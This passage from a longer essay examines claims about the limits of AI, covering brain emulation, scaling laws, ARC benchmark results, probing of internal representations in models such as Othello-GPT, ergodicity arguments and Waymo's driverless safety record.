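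The researchers then described a brain that chemicals and extreme cold had preserved perfectly, with its structure intact but all activity stopped. They asked how likely it was that such a brain would hold enough information, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so few people held a view close to the median.

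The respondents gave a median probability of 40 per cent that somebody could in theory use a preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced its long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity while it was alive. The difference fits the animal evidence, where structure alone was a poor guide and measurements of activity helped a great deal. However, nobody knows how to make such recordings for an individual human.

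The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm brain by about 2045, a mouse brain by 2065 and a human brain by 2125. Kurzweil expects people to have merged with machines by 2045, the date these neuroscientists gave for the worm.

Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists contacted and 7 per cent of the broader group replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, so the results may not be representative. The survey also predates the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, which could speed up the tracing of neurons and the fitting of models. Physicians appear more doubtful about a related idea. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 28 per cent of physicians found it plausible that preservation might allow some form of revival, and 47 per cent found it implausible. They were judging whether a patient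 might live again, which requires much more than readable memories.

### Intelligence without a brain map

Machines could reach human-level intelligence even if all these projects failed, since developers built today's language models without copying a brain. The artificial neurons in these models resemble real ones only loosely, and developers didn't need to know, for example, how a mouse stores the layout of a maze. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected in 2005 that studying the brain in detail would supply many of the principles for intelligent software.

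There is also a theoretical reason why a brain map may be unnecessary. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that networks with very different wiring can perform the same task. This makes it difficult to work out from behaviour how a brain does something. But an engineer who only wants a machine that can do the task needs just one network that works, and it need not be the one that evolved.

The difficulty of modelling brains is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction of human-level AI by 2029, because a language model can be brilliant without containing anything that works like a real neuron. It is much stronger evidence against the feasibility of the artificial neocortex that Kurzweil wants to attach to the living one. Virtual neurons would have to exchange signals with real ones, including perhaps the chemical signals that the worm's wiring diagram never showed.

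## From Go to language models: data, symbols and the world they describe

Developers who build intelligent machines without a map of the brain have relied mainly on data. Two of Gilder's assumptions concern these machines. The big data assumption is about the value of ever larger datasets, and the binary reality assumption is about the links between symbols and things. When Gilder published *Gaming AI* in 2020, the most famous of these machines played board games.

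### A board with nothing outside it

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In an interview in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020), Gilder says such victories don't impress him because in a game like Go, "the symbols and the objects are the same." A computer's list of which points hold which stones includes everything that matters to the game, while a list of a patient's symptoms leaves out most facts about the patient.

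Gilder is right about Go. A program that simulates a game of Go has played a real game, so it can gain experience as fast as its processors allow.

He is less convincing when he adds that a computer running through games at billions of cycles a second will obviously beat any human. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search, and for decades programs on fast computers lost to good amateurs. AlphaGo had to learn to judge a position without playing out every continuation, first from about 160,000 games between strong human players and then by playing against itself.

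Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started in 2017 with the rules and random play. Before each move, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the program used those estimates to search ahead. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Within three days the program had played nearly five million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* mentions this result but doesn't say how the program learned.

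In a passage of *Gaming AI* quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines*, Gilder describes AI as resting on an enormous look at the past and calls its interpretation of the world a view in a "rearview mirror". AlphaGo Zero learned without any record of human games, yet it came up with moves that professionals went on to study. It could do this only because Go is the sort of closed world that Gilder describes, in which the rules settle exactly what follows each move and who has won. Nobody can write such rules for a hospital ward, and a program that practised on simulated patients would become an expert on the simulation rather than on real patients. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that machines need a huge record of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that they can cope where symbols differ from the objects they represent.

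### What more text is worth

Language models do need a huge collection of text. Developers train them on it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The standard measure of error, called the loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. People usually call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built with its help:

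L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the third as the error from having a finite dataset.

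The DeepMind team estimated β, the exponent in the data term, at 0.28. Doubling the data therefore multiplies that term by 2^−0.28, which is about 0.82, and so cuts the data-related part of the error by about 18 per cent. The same percentage cut is worth less each time, because it applies to a smaller remainder. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the team's published values, the data term for a model of that kind would shrink as follows:

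| Training tokens | Data-related error | Reduction from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 0.029 |
| 5.6 trillion | 0.111 | 0.024 |
| 11.2 trillion | 0.091 | 0.020 |

The last doubling takes four times as much new text as the first and lowers the loss by about two thirds as much. Halving the data term takes roughly 12 times the data. The first doubling lowers the total loss by only 1.5 per cent, because the total starts at about 1.94 and most of that would remain however much data were added.

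Other researchers have obtained somewhat different numbers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and found an exponent of 0.353, which makes each doubling worth about 22 per cent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula poorly predicts the loss of large models from small ones, and that its errors grow with the gap in computing power. The formula is still in use, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five numbers in a study of how to make such experiments cheaper. Any positive exponent gives diminishing returns, so the argument about Gilder doesn't depend on which estimate is best.

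Developers also have to balance the amount of training text against the size of the model. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, so on a fixed budget more text means a smaller model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how developers first got this balance wrong. An analysis from 2020 had relied on the early stages of training runs, which made large models with little training look better than they were. GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of that year, was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla team later recommended about 20. Some developers now go far beyond that, because a small model with a great deal of training is cheap to run.

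The Chinchilla formula supports the first half of Gilder's big data assumption, since its data term always falls as the dataset grows, but it contradicts the second half, that returns do not diminish. Anyone who plans a training run with the formula accepts diminishing returns, so AI developers don't hold the assumption as Gilder states it. His 2020 book came out before the formula, but the 2020 analysis that the formula replaced already included diminishing returns.

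Progress need not stop as a result. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a small improvement in the average can reflect a large one in the few tokens on which a proof or a computer program depends. Developers have also found ways to improve models without more text.

### Cereal and cardboard

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, has a different complaint about big data. He and Jay Cordes argue in *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020) that large datasets contain vast numbers of meaningless patterns. In Mind Matters, he cites a study in a respected scientific journal that predicted an unborn baby's sex from how much breakfast cereal the mother ate. He also cites predictions of Bitcoin prices based on the stock returns of companies that make paperboard containers. Smith says a computer cannot recognise such patterns as nonsense because it does not grasp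 what any pattern means.

These patterns arise easily. If someone compares every pair among 1,000 unrelated series of numbers, there are 499,500 comparisons. A statistical test that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of chance results as real will produce about 25,000 connections, all of them spurious. With 2,000 series, the number rises to about 100,000.

Adding more series to a dataset creates more opportunities for coincidental correlations, but adding more observations of the same series makes those correlations weaker. Two unrelated series with 100 independent observations each will typically show a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative. With 10,000 observations each, it is around 0.01. Smith's warning applies to people who search many variables with relatively few observations of each, and for them a bigger dataset may well be worse.

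One of Smith's examples actually relied on too little data. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked high government debt to poor economic growth, and Smith blames their study for budget cuts that caused deep recessions. Their post-war comparison covered about 20 rich countries, and its most notorious fault was a spreadsheet error that left out five of them.

Smith mainly objects to researchers who find a pattern, invent a theory to explain it and then test the theory on the same data. He notes that some journals now ask researchers to submit an analysis plan beforehand. Developers of language models use a similar safeguard when they measure the loss on text they kept out of training. A pattern that existed in the training text only by chance won't help the model predict the held-out text.

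Fresh text does not protect against patterns that are real in what people write but false about the world. If a misconception is common on the internet, a model will predict internet text better by reproducing it. Smith's complaint overlaps with Gilder's here, because the problem is the mismatch between words and the things they describe rather than coincidence.

### Practice and longer reasoning

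Since Chinchilla, developers have supplemented data in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. The model produces much of its own training material, much like AlphaGo Zero. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. These fields most resemble a game, which is consistent with Gilder's argument, although they are much larger than Go.

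The other addition is longer reasoning. Before it answers, a model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and drops those that fail. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind a well-known series of reasoning tests, considered the arrival of such systems as important as the invention of large language models. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model spends more time on a task. Developers have improved models by combining several methods, even though each has diminishing returns.

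### The ARC test from 2019 to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, Gilder himself turned to ARC, a test that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a machine learns something new. Each puzzle gives a few examples in which an unstated rule turns one coloured grid into another, for instance by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers help little because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

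In *Freedom and the Future*, a review of a book by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, Gilder (2026) describes Frey's use of the ARC test. Gilder writes that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024, but their ARC scores stayed close to zero, and a version of GPT-4 scored around 5 per cent. Two people who tried the original puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

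Those numbers are about right for language models that answered without extended reasoning, but the period they cover ends just before scores rose. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning systems, scored 76 per cent on the original test. ARC Prize then introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, after checking that at least two ordinary people could solve each puzzle. The best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on the new test.

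The results of the 2026 contest came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. Her system used openly available AI and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

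The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts a model into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the aim, so the model has to explore, guess what counts as winning and plan. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two of the spring's leading models scored below 1 per cent. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave very different figures, which Faisal has for December.

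| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The alternative keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this change alone tripled the score of an earlier model. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, but the higher scores seem a fair measure of what a machine can do, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

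GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening.

The years of near-zero scores support one of Gilder's points, since ten-thousandfold growth in language models had not produced this ability. Size isn't always necessary either. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. But Gilder used the old scores to argue that new skills require a creativity machines lack, and by the time his review appeared, the evidence weighed against this claim.

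He can still reply that a grid of coloured squares is like a Go board, because nothing outside it matters, so a perfect ARC score would not test the binary reality assumption.

### Twelve eggs

Gilder takes his argument about symbols from Peirce. Mind Matters illustrates Peirce's theory with a carton of eggs. Someone looks at the eggs and thinks "12". The numeral is the sign and the eggs are the object. The numeral's shape has nothing to do with eggs, so the link between them depends on the interpretant, the person's understanding.

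In Gilder's view, AI theorists who deny the interpretant do not close the gap between sign and object, which then fills with bias, hidden assumptions and noise. The Independent Institute's review of his book applies this to a program that labels photographs. During training, the program receives pixels and labels, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce errors. The reviewer says that nothing inside the system ever interprets a picture as a picture of something.

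Gilder also worries that when many people each interpret a symbol for themselves, they can correct one another, whereas a single interpretation made by machine learning repeats its mistakes everywhere. This practical concern is sensible in a world where a billion people consult a handful of models. But it would apply equally if the models understood everything they produced, so it doesn't help to show that they lack an interpretant.

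His treatment of Go exposes a difficulty in the main argument. He tells Marks that Go is easy for machines because symbol and object are identical, so no interpretant is needed to connect them. Yet in *Gaming AI*, as Mind Matters quotes it, he writes of the stones that "With no interpretant, there is no strategy and no symbolic meaning," and adds that without one nobody wins or loses and no game exists. Either Go needs an interpretant as much as anything else does, and AlphaGo won without one, or Go doesn't need one and can't be the symbol of AI's futility that he makes it.

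He can avoid this problem by separating the complaint that AlphaGo has no relation to winning and losing from the complaint that it is unaware of playing a game. The Independent Institute's reviewer makes the first complaint, but AlphaGo Zero's training depended on calculating who had won each of millions of games. The program presumably had no awareness that it was playing a game, but a machine can keep track of something without knowing what it is.

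Peirce's own theory is also more compatible with machine understanding than it appears here. Mind Matters treats the conscious person as the interpretant and concludes that, if Peirce is right, no quantity of processors could produce one. But Peirce distinguished the interpretant from the interpreter. He defined it as the effect a sign produces, which could be a thought, a feeling or an action, such as a soldier's movement on hearing an order. By that standard, a car's braking at a stop sign might count as a simple interpretant. Peirce did doubt, in an 1887 essay on reasoning machines, that machines could be original. But to conclude from Peirce's theory of signs that machines cannot understand, Gilder needs the further premise that only a conscious mind can supply the kind of interpretant that matters.

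### A man with a rule book

The philosopher John Searle argued for something close to that premise in 1980. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who reads English but no Chinese sits alone while people outside pass him notes in Chinese. He chooses which characters to send back by following an English rule book that identifies them only by shape. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to someone fluent, but the man has no idea what any of the notes are about. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

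Kurzweil replied in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, to which Searle contributed a chapter, and again in his 2005 book. He says the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and records. Kurzweil points out that he understands English although none of his neurons does. He also thinks the story makes the system sound misleadingly small. A rule book that could sustain any conversation would be immense, and a man working through it by hand might need many lifetimes to answer one note.

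Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the book and works outdoors, doing everything in his head. The man is then the entire system, Searle argued, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender of Kurzweil can reply that the memorised program would be a second system in the same head, much as one computer can simulate another, and that asking the man whether he understands Chinese tests the wrong system. Searle found this absurd, but many philosophers do not.

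Neither side proves its case. The systems reply shows that the man's failure to understand doesn't settle whether the whole system understands, but it gives no reason to think that the system does. Kurzweil's example of neurons shows that understanding can arise from parts that don't understand. Searle agreed, since he thought brains produce understanding through their biology, but he denied that a program could produce it merely by having the right form.

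Searle's argument matters less to the forecast of human-level machines than to the forecast of a merger. He stipulates that the machine's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so he grants it all the ability that the first forecast requires and denies only that it understands. But if Searle is right, layers of virtual neurons could make a person far more capable without adding anything to what that person understands.

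### What a model of Othello contains

Searle's man gives no sign of picturing what the notes describe. Researchers can investigate whether a trained network contains anything like a picture, and a board game was again a simple place to start.

In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. The researchers gave the model only lists of moves from 20 million legal games, with each move written as a token. They did not show it a board or tell it the rules, but it learned to predict a legal next move almost every time.

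They then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. After the network had processed the moves so far, the probes identified whether each square was empty, black or white with about 98 per cent accuracy, compared with about 74 per cent for an untrained network of the same design.

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the network's internal activity until a probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. The model, known as Othello-GPT, had evidently built an internal representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

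### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has to learn a new task from a few examples relies on the structure of the world that produced its data. They compare this with the step from Johannes Kepler, who worked out that planets move in ellipses, to Isaac Newton, who explained the ellipses by a force. Newton's law also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets.

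The team simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. It scored above 0.9999 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, including on systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the masses of the bodies and the distance between them. Given one per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the forces there poorly.

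Vafa and colleagues also looked for the formula that best described the model's answers. When they did the same for a comparison program that was given the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time. The model's answers produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and did not include distance. They conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but failed at other tasks.

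They also tested models on Othello. When a model that relies on the board learns a new task, it should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board and differently if they don't. On treating same-board lists alike, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves, about the same as one without that training. On treating different-board lists differently, training lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62. The models tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers asked a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

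This is consistent with the experiments on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues showed that a network held information about the board and used it for the task it had learned. Vafa and colleagues showed that such information may be incomplete and that a model may not use it for a different task. Similarly, a student can pass an exam by learning which method fits which type of question.

### From Vafa's ellipses to a map of Texas

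*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the model that Vafa's team released, suggests that the failure with gravity had a good deal to do with the model's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than distant ones. The model only partly learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it had little chance of recovering a law that depends on distance.

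Liu and colleagues gave their own models positions as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Predictions improved, but the models still did not learn Newton's law. When a model's input included 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of an ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well, so the model had learned to describe orbits as Kepler did. The researchers then limited the input to the latest two positions, which are all that Newton's mechanics needs when the steps are short. The probes then recovered the force with a score of 0.999, up from about 0.9.

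The Keplerian version was better at long-range prediction because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Vafa's simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a model could predict their orbits from ellipses without representing a force. To that extent, the earlier result shows that a model learns what its task rewards, but not that networks of this type cannot represent Newton's law.

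In Liu's experiments with 7,000 bins, adding training examples improved how well the model represented position, but more and more slowly. Choosing better symbols, by cutting the number of bins to 128, improved it dramatically, which more data had not done.

Gilder could fairly object that people made that choice. The researchers knew Newton's law, limited the model's input to suit it and knew what to look for with their probes. The model did not output an equation or a statement that it had found a force. These are also small models in artificial worlds, and a language model trained on physics textbooks is in a very different situation.

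Researchers have found similar internal representations in large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that simple probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2, which had learned about the world only from text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity associated with Texas appeared as an intermediate step before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced it with activity associated with California, the model's answer changed to match, as in Othello-GPT, and it named Sacramento.

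### Carrying information and meaning something

Together, the experiments count against the claim that computers hold only empty signs. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. Similarly, activity inside a network can carry information about a board, an orbit or the location of Dallas, and the network can use it. A text-trained model got that information from people who had seen the board or been to Texas, so human interpretants helped to make the link. But after training, the link works without anyone interpreting each symbol.

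However, the tree's rings mean nothing to the tree, and the experiments do not show that Texas means anything to Claude. A probe would give the same reading whether or not the model understood. No measurement of legal moves can settle whether a sign needs a conscious subject in order to mean something.

Gilder's phrase "reliable links" is about information, while his argument from Peirce is mostly about meaning. Read as a claim about information, the assumption is partly true. Links exist, and some are good enough for very difficult work, but they can have gaps that ordinary use doesn't reveal, as the cosine of a cosine shows. AI developers do not assume the links are always reliable, or they would not spend so much effort measuring how often their models are wrong. The forecast of human-level machines depends on links being reliable enough for the tasks in question, including tasks in places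 that change after the training data ends, but not on the machine finding anything meaningful.

In a merger, the human partner could do the interpreting, as people already do when they read a chatbot's answer and decide what it is about. This works while there are few enough answers to read. But Kurzweil wants the artificial part to do most of the thinking, and a person can't interpret a million times as much as before with the same brain. Either most of the added thought would have no meaning for the person, or the artificial neurons would have to share in the understanding as well as the calculation. Kurzweil needs the second to be true, and his reply to Searle shows only that it has not been ruled out.

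## Driverless cars and forecasting contests: can machines cope with a world that does not repeat?

A machine that has learned from the past has to work in a future that may differ from it. Gilder's ergodicity assumption is about this difficulty, but its wording, "the same inputs always produce the same outputs", describes determinism instead. Mind Matters objects that anyone who has managed a classroom, a lunch counter or a henhouse knows the world doesn't work that way.

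Most forecasters would agree that the same input can produce different outputs. Kurzweil was already describing the brain's wiring as semi-random in 2002, and language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can give two different answers to the same question. The forecast doesn't depend on determinism either, because a program can learn that a drug helps seven patients in ten without assuming that it helps all of them. Whether the same input always produces the same output depends on what counts as an input. The assumption is plainly false if an input is whatever an observer can see. If an input is the state of everything down to the last particle, nobody can check the assumption, because the same input never occurs twice.

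### A bet that grows on average and ruins its players

Mathematicians call a process ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. No single throw of a fair die can be predicted, but the process is ergodic because one die thrown 6,000 times averages about 3.5, and so do 6,000 dice thrown once. A marble released in a tray with two hollows moves predictably, yet it rolls into one hollow and stays there. Its average position over time therefore differs from the average position of many marbles released at different points, so the process is not ergodic.

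Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, uses a coin-toss bet to show how badly an average over parallel cases can mislead. Heads adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth, and tails takes away 40 per cent. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics*, works through the first toss for a player with $100, who has an even chance of gaining $50 or losing $40. The expected gain is $5, or 5 per cent of the player's wealth, and it remains 5 per cent on every later toss.

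Two tosses have four equally likely results:

| Tosses | Wealth, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $225 |
| Heads, tails | $90 |
| Tails, heads | $90 |
| Tails, tails | $36 |
| Average | $110.25 |

The average has grown by 5 per cent twice, but three of the four players have lost money. Gains and losses multiply, so one head and one tail, in either order, leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. Heads and tails come up about equally often in a long run, so each toss typically multiplies a single player's wealth by

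√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

This is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 tosses, the expected average across players is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players would be ahead, and a few players with enormous winnings account for the average.

Training data can mislead in a similar way. A hospital's records might cover thousands of patients for a few months each, and the average across them could be a poor guide to what happens to one patient over thirty years. But a computer given the odds of Peters's bet can easily calculate both growth rates, so a careful programmer can avoid this mistake. To show that machines cannot cope with the future, a critic needs an example in which the odds themselves keep changing.

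### Systems whose rules keep changing

In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) describe a world that does not repeat and conclude that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company. Barry Smith is a philosopher who also works on methods for organising scientific data.

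*Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, by the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), explains their reasoning in the first edition of their book, and the second edition keeps the core argument. They think that minds, markets and the weather are all complex systems in a demanding sense. Such a system gains and loses parts over time, its parts can change what they do, and its boundary with its surroundings shifts. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, small differences at the start can grow into large ones, and averaging over its possible states does not predict the path it will take. They also require that all four basic forces of physics play a role.

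Non-ergodicity is more troublesome in combination with the other items on this list. A statistician who watched enough of Peters's tosses could learn the odds. But if the coin changed shape every year, partly because players had read the statistician's last report, old tosses would be a poor guide to new ones. Landgrebe and Smith think societies work this way. They regard an AI system as a model built from data, which always come from the past. Such a model can only approximate a complex system, and they argue that the approximation will never be good enough for a machine to cope as people do.

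They apply the same reasoning to brain emulation. The brain is a complex system in their sense, so no set of algorithms could model it accurately enough to reproduce what it does.

Simon doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as this argument requires. Nobody can reliably predict whether it will rain next Saturday or which shares will rise, and people's best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. A machine can use the same models, so it can cope if they are good enough, and if they aren't, people can't cope either. Simon also points out that scientists often find an approximation that is accurate enough. For example, NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid even though the equations for three bodies pulling on one another have no general exact solution.

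Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people often cope without predicting anything. A farmer who doesn't know when the next storm will come can still tie down the roof and improvise when it arrives. This is true, but it weakens their case. If coping doesn't require accurate prediction, a machine that can't predict accurately might still cope. They would need a separate reason to think that machines cannot improvise.

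On emulation, Simon distinguishes copying one particular system from building another of the same kind. Meteorologists cannot calculate the exact minute a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave like hurricanes. Kurzweil's virtual neurons would need to behave like neocortex in general. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore weaker against them than against an exact copy of a person, which would drift from the original. Simon adds that training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because the network, like the marble in its hollow, can settle into one solution and never reach a better one. Digital systems may therefore have some of the complexity that Landgrebe and Smith find in brains.

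### Jaeger's small and large worlds

Johannes Jaeger, a researcher in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, offers a reason why living things might cope where machines can't. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as the game of Go, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite goal and a limited set of possible steps between them. The real world is a large one, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and where anyone trying to solve a problem must first decide what the problem is.

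Jaeger argues that no algorithm can make that decision. To search for a solution, a program needs a list of the features that matter. Choosing those features is another problem, which needs its own list, and so on without end. Organisms escape this regress because they have something at stake. A cell must keep making its own parts or it dies, so a nutrient and a toxin matter to it in different ways. Nothing matters to an algorithm, which can sit in storage for years and run as well as before. Its goals come from the people who build and use it.

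Unlike Landgrebe and Smith's argument, this one does not accidentally rule out human competence. But Jaeger's example of a bacterium suggests how machines might avoid the problem. He says that evolution gave bacteria mechanisms for telling food from poison, so a bacterium never has to work through the endless series of lists. Training might similarly give a machine a sense of which features matter without anyone writing them down. GPT-6 Astra has already worked out the aims of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, although Jaeger could fairly call those small worlds.

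He could also reply that a trained machine's aims still come from outside it. That may be true, and it may show that the machine doesn't care about anything, but it doesn't show what the machine can or can't do. If a car stops for a child, it has avoided the child whether or not anything matters to the car.

The argument also does little to weaken the idea of a merger, because a person joined to a machine would still be alive and have goals. Jaeger recommends thinking of useful algorithms as "intelligence augmentation", tools that people use to extend their abilities. Kurzweil wants a much closer connection, but his design includes a living brain that supplies the goals.

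### Driverless taxis on mapped streets

City traffic is a good test of these arguments because drivers, cyclists and pedestrians constantly react to one another, and Mind Matters used it as one in 2020. A Level 4 car can drive itself without a human ready to take over, but only inside a set area or under set conditions, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. The serious part of the car industry was then working on Level 4, which Mind Matters called "a straw in the wind" against the Singularity.

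Mind Matters was right about the industry's direction. Six years later, driverless taxis still operate only in limited areas, but they have become an ordinary way to get around some American cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 15 markets by 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, although its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

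The limited areas where Waymo's driverless cars operate are growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week in October. Entering a new city takes longer because people first have to drive the cars around to map it and then supervise tests (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

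Waymo publishes a count of the crashes its cars had over 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. It compares this count with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected of human drivers |
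|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | about 389 |

El Español gives the underlying rates for all injury crashes as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The figure for serious crashes implies that Waymo's cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58.

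Waymo does this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but the result has been stable. An earlier Waymo study, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93 per cent. The average human driver is also fairly easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Deaths are too rare to compare directly, because Americans die on the roads a little over once per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only around three fatal crashes over the distance in the latest analysis.

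Even with these reservations, the record is strong evidence against the idea that machines can cope only with what they have seen before. A car's map includes the kerbs and traffic lights, but not the cyclist who swerves round a parked van. The scene at a busy junction never repeats exactly, and Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions. Its cars need only a good enough approximation of the traffic, updated many times a second, rather than an exact model.

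### Roadworks on Highway 101

The cars do worse when the road changes. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred in May. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel.

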